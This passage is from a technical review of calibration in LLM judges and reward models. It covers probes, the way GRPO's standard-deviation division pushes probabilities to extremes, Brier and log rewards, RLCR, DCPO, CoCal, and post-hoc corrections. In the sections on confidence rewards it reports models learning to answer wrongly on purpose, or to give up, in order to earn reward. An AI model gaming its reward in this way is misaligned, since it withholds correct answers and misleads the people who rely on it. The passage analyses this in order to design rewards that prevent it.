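| RewardBench | 0.145 → 0.190 | 0.067 → 0.140 | 0.106 → 0.128 |

On the correctness part of PPE, the small J1 judge's vote share had an ECE of 0.260, while its probe had an ECE of 0.069. This suggests that the judge still contains information about whether a verdict is right after training, even when the usual readouts are badly calibrated. But a probe can have a low ECE without separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so the next table gives the AUROC on JudgeBench.

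| Readout | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.468 → 0.507 | 0.515 → 0.596 | 0.515 → 0.643 |
| Stated confidence | 0.468 → 0.535 | 0.580 → 0.620 | 0.692 → 0.689 |
| Probe | 0.524 → 0.554 | 0.581 → 0.632 | 0.712 → 0.691 |

Most of these values are higher after training, so the information survived. But the other readouts had not lost much of it. On the J1 judges, the probe's AUROC was at most 0.02 higher than stated confidence's. The probe mainly helped by lowering confidence to a realistic level, which it learned to do from 4,000 labels that the other readouts did not have. With those labels, a simple correction after training, such as temperature scaling, might achieve much of the same improvement.

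On RewardBench, the probe underestimated the large J1 judge's accuracy. The judge was right 94.4% of the time, but an ECE of 0.140 implies that the probe's average estimate was only about 80%. The probe was trained on PPE, where the judge was right about 70% of the time. Its estimates were higher on RewardBench, where the pairs are easier, but not high enough to match the judge's accuracy.

Which loss calibrates the probe better depends on the benchmark. In a separate comparison on the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, log loss gave the probe an ECE of 0.065 on RewardBench and 0.218 on JudgeBench, while the Brier score gave 0.120 and 0.062. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is preferable in fields such as medicine and law, where accepting a wrong verdict does more harm than an unnecessary check. A developer who mostly judges easy pairs would do better with labels from similar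 pairs. The probe also needs access to the judge's hidden states, and may need refitting whenever the judge is trained further.

### How written reasoning narrows the verdicts

The prompted judges and their J1 counterparts all reasoned before answering, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the differences between them, though it may explain some of the overconfidence they share. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning also narrowed the distribution over possible verdicts in settings other than GPT-4o choosing between answers. They tested GPT-4o and the small Llama model on two test sets, and had the judges score answers separately, score them in pairs, or choose between them. Reasoning narrowed the distribution in all twelve comparisons, by 27% to 97%.

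This narrowing lowers accuracy most when a developer uses the judge's whole score distribution. When the Llama judge scored answers separately and the researchers used the mean of its score distribution, its accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. The difference was smaller when they used only the most probable score, with accuracy of 69.6% with reasoning and 72.2% without.

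A narrower distribution can still be a better forecast. When the Llama judge chose between two answers, reasoning lowered its mean squared error from 0.214 to 0.187 because the judge was right more often. GPT-4o's squared error on such choices was always lowest without reasoning.

Wang and colleagues generated only one piece of reasoning per case, so their results don't show whether a judge would reach the same conclusion if it reasoned again.

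### An audit of 14 judges

Tian and colleagues ran 14 models repeatedly as judges on the 350 JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o. Their audit covers larger models and all three readouts, but it doesn't compare the same models before and after training. The table gives accuracy in the stated-confidence runs and the ECE of each readout. Token-probability results cover eight models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Vote share | Token probability |
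|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.185 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% | 0.273 | 0.181 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 0.310 | 0.151 | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.7% | 0.327 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
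| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 49.7% | 0.362 | 0.479 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 0.305 | 0.144 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 0.570 | 0.674 | 0.661 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

Accuracy varies far more than confidence across the 14 judges. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average stated confidence of 82% to 95% for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averages about 70%. The other 13 judges range in accuracy from 20% to 77%. As with the Llama judges, ranking them by ECE largely ranks them by accuracy.

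DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, and R1 went through extensive reinforcement learning to reason. R1 has the lower ECE on every readout, and the difference is largest for token probability, where R1's ECE is 0.068 and V3's is 0.508. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a judge's calibration worse. It is weak evidence about the effect of the training itself, because R1 could reason at length before it began its reply. The prompt required the verdict before any explanation, so V3 had to give its verdict almost immediately.

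The judges also differed in how well their vote shares were calibrated. For GPT-4.1, the error rate over ten runs was 36.9% and the ECE was 0.349, so the ten runs must nearly always have agreed. For DeepSeek-R1, the error rate was 14.6% and the ECE was only 0.072. The two distilled R1 models, which learned to reason by imitating R1, also had an ECE of little more than half their error rate. Judges that reason at length can thus reach different verdicts in different runs, and this disagreement is useful for estimating confidence. Vote share was better calibrated than stated confidence for these three models, but worse for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

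The absolute numbers should be treated with caution, because four judges scored well below 50%. The two-order scoring rule that Tan and colleagues use would produce such scores, as would counting unreadable replies as wrong. Either would exaggerate overconfidence. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues measured 64.4% accuracy for their 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and an ECE of 0.145 for its stated confidence. In the audit, Llama-3.3-70B had 42.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.474. The two tests used different prompts and somewhat different sets of pairs, so the scoring rule may not be the only reason for the gap.

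Tian and colleagues also gave one model the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several judges and asked it for a final decision. With Qwen3-235B-A22B in this role, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and ECE rose from 0.393 to 0.441. The fall in Qwen3's ECE again came mostly from higher accuracy, since its average confidence rose slightly.

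### What developers report about judges used in training

In some recent systems, the judge and the policy are the same model. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers by written criteria. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes its own criteria and then ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

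The Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work, but none of the three reports gives calibration figures. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who pointed out this gap, work for FuturixAI, which has an interest in the matter because it develops its own judge.

The J1 results show why the omission matters. When the policy is also the judge, every round of reinforcement learning can change the judge's accuracy and its confidence, and the two may not change together. Calibration measured before training may no longer hold a few hundred steps later, so a developer would have to measure it again at successive checkpoints. A tournament that records only the winner of each comparison doesn't use the probabilities directly, but it gives the same weight to a verdict the judge would reach in 51% of runs as to one it would reach in 99%.

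## Training a judge with a reward for accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning can improve a judge's calibration if the reward is a proper scoring rule, because the judge then gets the highest average reward by reporting the true probability. The one study below that trained judges this way brought their probabilities closer to the actual split among the labels for both models it tested. But a routine step in GRPO can cancel this improvement and push the probabilities back to the extremes, and some rewards for confidence teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose.

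### The 70/30 question under a Brier reward

Suppose again that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and that the label comes from one rater chosen at random. The judge writes a probability p that the rater prefers A. Its reward is 1 minus the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if the rater picked B.

| Reported probability | Reward if the rater picks A | Reward if the rater picks B | Average |
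|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The average reward is 0.79 − (p − 0.7)², so the judge loses the square of the difference between p and the true probability, 0.7. Certainty was the best policy on this question under a right-or-wrong reward, but now p = 1 earns an average of 0.70, less than the 0.75 the judge would get by answering 0.5 to report that it has no idea.

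The judge learns that the right probability is 0.7 from many similar pairs, not from any single comparison. The reward rises with p at a rate of 2(1 − p) when the rater picked A, and falls at a rate of 2p when the rater picked B. Averaged over many pairs, the upward effect is 0.7 × 2(1 − p) and the downward effect is 0.3 × 2p, which are equal at p = 0.7.

The reward also favours consistency. A judge that reports 60% in half its runs and 80% in the other half averages 70%, but it earns 0.78 instead of the 0.79 it would earn by reporting 70% every time. A perfectly trained judge would therefore always report 70% for A. A developer who counted how often it favoured A would get a vote share of 100%, so after this kind of training the stated probability is the number to use.

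A reward based on the log score also works. Li and colleagues tried both rewards. For the log version, they limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 so that the penalty for any mistake could not exceed 6.9. They gave unreadable outputs the lowest available reward, which removed any advantage in not answering.

### A test on two judges

The judges in this experiment were Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the pairs came from a public collection of answers by 11 open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the pairs using one of seven personas chosen at random, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concise writing. The "everyday user" persona had four times the weight of each of the others.

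Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, using 50,000 labels for each. The labels covered 50,000 pairs with one label each for reinforcement learning, and 5,000 pairs with ten labels each for supervised training, which taught the judge to write the share of votes for answer B. They then tested every judge on 1,000 new pairs with ten labels each.

The table also includes temperature scaling, a correction that divides the untrained judge's log-odds by one fitted constant. "Distance" is the mean squared distance between the judge's probability and the vote share.

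| Judge | Method | Agreement with majority | Distance | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Untrained, stated after reasoning | 78.9% | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.145 |
| Gemma | Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Gemma | Supervised | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| Gemma | Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Gemma | Log reward | 85.5% | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
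| Qwen | Untrained, stated after reasoning | 72.4% | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Qwen | Temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen | Supervised | 82.6% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Qwen | Brier reward | 85.8% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Qwen | Log reward | 82.4% | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

On Qwen, the Brier reward did best on every measure. On Gemma, it gave the best Brier score, but temperature scaling gave a lower ECE. Much of the improvement in the Brier score came from better verdicts.

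The ECE figures can mislead because the researchers calculated ECE and the Brier score against the majority verdict, skipping ties, while the judge had learned to predict the share of votes. If every pair split 70 to 30, a judge that reported 70% each time would predict the vote share perfectly, yet its ECE would be 0.30 because the majority side is always counted as correct. The distance from the vote share is the fairer measure, and the Brier reward did best on it for both models. Even a perfect judge would not score zero on this measure, because chance alone contributes about 0.02 with ten votes on a 70/30 pair.

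The log reward did worse than the Brier reward throughout. Li and colleagues suspect that its heavy penalties made training unstable.

They also conclude that many pairs with one label each are more useful than a few pairs with ten. The main comparison can't establish this, since the two groups differ in training method as well as in labels. A further run on Qwen supports the conclusion by holding the method constant. Reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each improved on the untrained judge but did worse than reinforcement learning on the 50,000 pairs.

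Training also reduced position bias. With the Brier reward, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 81% to 89% for Gemma and from 64% to 90% for Qwen. For Qwen, the average gap between the probabilities given to the same answer in the two orders fell from 0.31 to 0.10. The training data contained each pair in both orders, so a judge that favoured one position would have lost reward on half of the data.

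These results all measure agreement with Gemini playing a role, and there is less evidence about agreement with people. On 1,000 pairs labeled by three human annotators, the Brier-trained judges matched the majority about 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but the researchers reported no calibration scores for those pairs. In a separate test, people preferred the older of two Gemma models in 43% of 900 comparisons. The closest fine-tuned judge predicted 37%, while one untrained readout predicted 74%. This result is encouraging, but it tests only an average win rate.

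### How dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward

GRPO usually divides rewards by the group's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec explain why this is harmful when the outcome is partly random.

Take the 70/30 question and suppose that half of a judge's attempts report 0.7 and half report 0.9. All attempts face the same label. If the rater picked A, the attempts at 0.9 earn 0.99 and those at 0.7 earn 0.91, so the attempts at 0.9 are 0.04 above the group average. If the rater picked B, they earn 0.19 against 0.51, which puts them 0.16 below it. On average,

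0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02

and training correctly moves the judge away from 0.9.

Now add the division. The standard deviation is 0.04 when the rater picks A and 0.16 when the rater picks B, so the advantage of reporting 0.9 becomes +1 in the first case and −1 in the second:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Under the Brier reward, a confident mistake lost four times as much reward as a confident success gained. The division removed that difference, so training now moves the judge towards 0.9. Once most attempts report 0.9, the same effect moves the judge towards 0.99, and it ends up as confident as a right-or-wrong reward would have made it.

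When the reports are widely spread, the bias is small because the standard deviation of the rewards is about the same for either label. The bias grows as the reports gather on one side of 50%, which creates a feedback loop. Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate version of this result for any scoring rule. They trained models only with a log reward, and checked the Brier reward by calculating the advantages that GRPO would assign.

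The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of positive outcomes, and a minimal model that picked a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, the model picked 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 50% and 0.01 for every category with a rate below 50%. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a given gene would strongly change a pattern of gene activity in cells. The data came from real experiments with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

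| Algorithm | Artificial questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four algorithms, at 75% on the artificial questions and 67% to 68% on the gene experiments, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The gene result somewhat exaggerates the damage in practice, because the researchers evaluated GRPO at the same late stage as the other algorithms. Its reward on validation data had started to fall much earlier, and a developer might have stopped training then.

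The same conditions apply to a judge trained on single preference labels, though neither experiment involved a judge. Training scores every attempt on a pair against the same label, which is partly random.

Li and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether they used the division. It cites the original GRPO, which divides, but its own formula refers only to an "advantage estimate". The results offer weak evidence. ECE and the Brier score are equal for a judge that is always certain, and they were within 0.01 of each other for all four judges trained with reinforcement learning. For the Qwen judge with the log reward, both were 0.147. These judges may have drifted close to certainty, but other patterns of confidence can produce the same match, and the supervised Qwen judge shows it too. Near-certainty would also often have been right if Gemini's ten votes were mostly unanimous. A histogram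 of the judges' probabilities would show whether they were close to certain.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Li and colleagues' judges wrote a single number that served as both verdict and confidence. Most other work in this area trains a model to answer a question and then state how likely its answer is to be correct. The experiments in the rest of this section used factual questions, mathematics or code, and none involved judges.

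A scoring rule alone fails badly in this setting. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly and reports it honestly, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0%, the penalty is 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being correct. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

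reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is still highest when the model reports q = p, and it then equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability accurately.

Adding the log score to a reward for correctness is less safe, because a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. An honest model with a 50% chance of being correct would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher until the chance of success reaches about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove the general condition for avoiding this problem, which is that at every confidence level, the penalty after a correct answer may exceed the penalty after a wrong one by no more than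 the reward for correctness. With the Brier score, the excess is at most 1. With the log score, it grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed key paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to guess. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

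| Training set | Tested on | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other test sets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other test sets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

After the model was trained on HotpotQA with a right-or-wrong reward, its ECE equalled its error rate, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. Its AUROC was 0.50. Training with RLCR instead gave an AUROC of 0.69, so the stated confidence wasn't merely lower but also separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the other model was not trained to state a confidence and did so only when the researchers appended a request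 to its answer.

Calibration carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, and a judge's calibration may well also carry over only partly from the kind of comparison it was trained on to another kind.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a probability. This helped, but less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE was 0.09, and its outputs were less than half as long. When the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was prompted to write the same analysis, its ECE only fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

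### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or caution

Deliberate wrong answers have occurred in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared more than a dozen rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models, again without the division. Training Qwen2.5-3B with only the Brier or log score as its reward reduced its accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. The model had learned to give replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

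Adding a reward for correctness prevented this only if the scoring rule's weight was low enough. With the Brier penalty doubled, a model gains by giving up whenever its chance of success is below 50%. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, this reward lowered accuracy from 63% under a correctness-only reward to 53% on the easiest questions, and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. With a full-strength log score, accuracy was 20% on the easiest questions and 2% on the hardest. The relative loss was larger on hard questions, as expected if the model gives up where its chances are poor. The doubled Brier penalty did no visible harm on one of the mathematics datasets, so testing a reward on only one kind of task can miss this flaw.

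Every reward that avoids the flaw, except the correctness-only reward, has its highest expected value when the judge reports the true probability. These rewards differ in how much they penalize reporting a different probability. The table gives the expected loss from reporting 90% or 50% when the true chance is 70%. It uses the researchers' names for the rewards, and Brier-1 is the RLCR reward.

| Reward | Loss from reporting 90% | Loss from reporting 50% |
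|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. A model that could always find the true probability would behave the same under the last four rewards. Real models estimate it imperfectly, and their estimates should tend to err in the direction that the reward penalizes less.

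The experimental results broadly matched the order in the table. Across three models and several datasets, rewards near the top produced more overconfident models than rewards near the bottom. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, where many of its answers were unreadable. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Brier-1 and the hybrid both produced good calibration. However, the hybrid's caution could reduce accuracy. On the DeepMath problems that the researchers classed as easy, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy with the hybrid and 51% with Brier-1.

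### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR's theorem concerns the best possible behaviour under the reward, so training could still go badly before reaching it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that training must go badly, because in an overconfident model the direction of parameter change that raises accuracy fastest (the gradient) points partly against the one that reduces calibration error fastest.

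The proof assumes that a model tends to be more confident in its correct attempts than in its wrong ones. Under this assumption, training that makes correct attempts more common also raises average confidence, but an overconfident model's confidence needs to fall.

The proof's weakness is that it holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce the calibration error. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on correct attempts and 70% on wrong ones. At 40% accuracy, its average confidence is 78%, which is 38 points above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 50% and the model still states 90% and 70%, its average confidence rises to 80%, but the gap shrinks to 30 points. Higher accuracy can therefore raise confidence and still improve calibration, so the proof identifies one effect that works against calibration but doesn't show that a trade-off is unavoidable.

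The paper's remedy, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens receive a reward based on whether the answer is correct. The confidence tokens receive a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the attempt's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct attempts in its group.

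On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Ordinary GRPO had an accuracy of 57.4% and an ECE of 0.372 when the model had to state its confidence, and an accuracy of 60.4% when it only had to answer. When the researchers removed the separation of signals from DCPO, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, so mixing the signals seemed to make both worse.

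DCPO would need a change before anyone used it on a judge with single preference labels, because it uses absolute distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a judge always picks A on pairs where 70% of raters prefer A. All its attempts match the label on 70% of these pairs and none do on the rest, so the target is always 1 or 0. The average penalty is then 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.42 for stating the accurate 70%. Using squared distance instead would fix this.

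Other teams' reruns do not agree on how these methods rank. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, introduced CoCal, which leaves confidence out of the policy's training. It trains the policy with ordinary GRPO and uses the same attempts to train a small separate network to predict, from the policy's hidden states, whether each answer is correct. On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, RLCR's accuracy was 9.9 percentage points below CoCal's, and DCPO's was 5.0 points below. CoCal had an ECE of 0.096, RLCR 0.105 and DCPO 0.139. RLCR was less accurate than DCPO, as in DCPO's own paper, but it was better calibrated, whereas DCPO's paper found it worse calibrated.

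Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, varied the weight of the Brier penalty in RLCR's reward. Changing the weight traded accuracy against calibration, and no weight consistently improved both. They also report that RLCR was less accurate and less well calibrated overall than ordinary GRPO. However, they measured GRPO's confidence with a trained probe and took RLCR's from its text, so the comparison varies the measurement method as well as the reward. On the fairly easy MATH-500 benchmark, RLCR was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.065 against GRPO's 0.203.

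GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain some of the disagreement. Damani and colleagues removed it, but the three later papers all describe GRPO with the division. If the versions of RLCR in those papers kept it, they were weaker than the original method.

### Choices for a trainer

Which reward is safe depends on what the judge writes. A judge that reports only the probability that one of two answers is better can train on the Brier reward alone, because it has no separate verdict to get wrong on purpose. If it gives a verdict and then its confidence in that verdict, "A, 95%" and "B, 5%" get the same Brier score, so nothing pushes the judge to pick the better answer. Adding a reward for correctness solves this. On the 70/30 question, "A, 70%" then earns 0.49 on average and "B, 30%" earns 0.09. The Brier term should have no more weight than the correctness term.

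Removing GRPO's division has no drawback and matters most when labels are noisy, as preference labels are. The developer should also monitor the distribution of stated probabilities during training. If they cluster near 0% and 100% on pairs that raters disagree on, something is overriding the scoring rule, regardless of the reward curve.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed labelling budget for training is better spent on single labels for many pairs than on several labels for fewer pairs. Part of the budget should still go to test pairs with several labels each, because a single label can't show whether labellers disagree. A developer who labels with an AI model should collect at least these test labels from people, because a proper scoring rule calibrates the judge to whoever supplied the training labels.

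The plain Brier reward is a sensible default. A reward that favours caution makes sense when a confident wrong verdict does much more harm than a hesitant right one, provided the developer checks that accuracy does not fall.

A separate predictor like CoCal's is useful when the judge's verdicts are already good enough and its hidden states are accessible. It doesn't affect the verdicts, and it adds about 0.2 milliseconds to each response, which takes roughly 370 milliseconds to generate. But the confidence the judge writes stays the same, so any system that reads the judge's text would still get the old values.

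Before training a judge this way, the developer should try correcting the untrained judge's probabilities with the same labels. On Gemma, a correction with one fitted constant gave a slightly lower ECE than reinforcement learning on 50,000 labels. But the constant could not improve the verdicts. The trained judge agreed with the majority on 87% of pairs, compared with 81% for the corrected judge.

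## Correcting a judge's probabilities after training

A developer can correct a judge's probabilities without changing the judge. The developer uses labelled verdicts to fit a rule that converts each reported probability into one closer to the observed accuracy. A rule with a single fitted number can remove most of a judge's overconfidence, sometimes with as few as 16 labels. But one number can't fix errors that differ between groups of answers, and a rule fitted on one kind of task can make the probabilities worse on another.

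### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every probability by one number, the temperature T:

corrected probability = σ( ln(p / (1 − p)) / T )

Here σ is the logistic function. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from 50%. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled verdicts. For a reward model, the log-odds are the score gap, so dividing every score by T has the same effect.

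The example judge used earlier to compare calibration scores gave 800 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and was right on 80% of them. The log-odds are 2.94 for 0.95 and 1.39 for 0.80, so lowering the judge's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 takes a temperature of 2.94 / 1.39 = 2.1.

The same judge gave another 200 verdicts with a confidence of 0.60. The same temperature shrinks their log-odds from 0.41 to 0.19, which lowers the confidence to 0.55. The judge was right on 65% of these verdicts, so the temperature that corrects the confident group doubles the error in this one from 5 points to 10. Expected calibration error (ECE) still falls from 0.13 to 0.02, because the confident group is four times as large. But a developer who sends low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would now send more than necessary.

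Temperature scaling also can't move a probability across 50%. This rarely matters for a judge that compares two answers, since it is usually right more than half the time. It matters more for a model that estimates whether a single answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) corrected the stated confidence of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling, which fits one more number, lowered it to 0.008. A model that is right about 20% of the time would be expected to show this pattern, because no temperature can bring its confidence below 50%.

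### Platt scaling and histogram binning

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds a number b:

corrected probability = σ( a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b )

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0. For the example judge, a = 0.30 and b = 0.50 change 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.65, so both groups are now calibrated.

If p is the probability that the first answer is better, rather than the judge's confidence in its own verdict, setting the added number b to 0.50 raises a probability of 50% to 62%. This favors the first answer whatever it contains, which makes sense only if the judge is biased against the first position.

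Histogram binning sorts the labelled verdicts into bins by probability and replaces each probability with the observed accuracy in its bin. It can correct errors of any shape, but every bin needs its own labels. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, an estimate from 20 labels will typically be off by about 9 points, and one from 400 labels by about 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, *Wired for Overconfidence* found that histogram binning raised the Llama model's ECE from 0.176 to 0.232, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.026.

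The best correction method depends on the number of labels. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used fairly large training sets and found that histogram binning did about as well as Platt scaling, while temperature scaling could raise ECE by up to 0.19. With only 16 labels, Afrin and Shihab found that temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling. A developer with few labels should therefore start with temperature scaling and add Platt scaling's second parameter only if it lowers the log loss on held-out labels.

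### Averaging over both answer orders

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both answer orders needs no labels. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested this in *SCOPE* on four open judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of human preferences. Averaging lowered the ECE of the judges' token probabilities in all twelve comparisons, from a mean of 0.181 to 0.129. It also raised accuracy in all twelve, by up to 5 points.

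Much of the overconfidence remains, because a judge can be confidently wrong in both orders. A developer using both methods should average first and fit the temperature to the averages, since a temperature fitted to single runs would correct again for overconfidence that averaging had already removed.

### Errors that differ between groups

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts with a confidence of 0.80. In 100 of them it picked an answer from its own model family, and it was right 65 times. In the other 100 it was right 85 times. A temperature of 1.26 lowers every confidence to 0.75, which matches the judge's overall accuracy of 75%, so ECE becomes 0. But the judge is still 10 points overconfident when it picks its own family, and the correction increases its underconfidence on the other verdicts from 5 points to 10.

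CaLLM, the method introduced in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects many groups at once. It aims for multicalibration (accurate probabilities within every group), checked separately in each band of confidence. Let y be 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. For each group and band, CaLLM adds up y − p over the cases that belong to both and divides by the total number of cases. The result must satisfy

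|result| ≤ α × (noise scale of the group)

The noise scale reflects how much chance variation to expect in that group, and a smaller α makes the requirement stricter.

The fitting algorithm searches for groups where the average of y − p is far from zero, adjusts the probabilities in those groups, and repeats. The developer doesn't have to name the groups, because the algorithm looks for them in a compressed numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It receives this summary along with the judge's stated probability.

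CaLLM guarantees a limit on the bias for a group if the summary shows either which cases belong to the group or where the judge makes its errors. If it shows neither, the bias can remain even when the judge is perfectly calibrated overall. Giving the algorithm labels for which cases belong to a group removes this problem for that group. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups.

The main experiment corrected the stated probabilities of Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, on five preference datasets. The table groups comparisons by which answer is longer and gives the error in the worst group, measured with a variant of the Kuiper statistic.

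| Dataset | Pairs | Uncorrected | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,900 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| PPE, preference | 10,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

Each correction was fitted on four fifths of a dataset and tested on the rest. On MT-Bench, with only a few hundred labels, the corrections helped little.

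Some of the uncorrected error is general overconfidence, which temperature scaling can also reduce. On the Arena data, the uncorrected judge had exactly the same error for groups defined by answer position as for groups defined by model family, so general overconfidence probably accounts for both figures. CaLLM still had a lower error than temperature and Platt scaling for every type of group on every dataset. Temperature scaling came closer to CaLLM on log loss, which averaged 0.62 across the five datasets without correction, 0.53 with temperature scaling and 0.48 with CaLLM. Temperature scaling therefore achieved about two thirds of CaLLM's improvement by fitting a single number.

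### When a correction also raises accuracy

Unlike temperature scaling, which always leaves the same answer with the higher probability, CaLLM can reverse a judge's verdict. Suppose it reverses 100 of 1,000 verdicts and gives the new verdicts an average probability of 60%. If those probabilities are accurate, 60 of the new verdicts are right, compared with 40 of the old ones, and overall accuracy rises by 2 percentage points.

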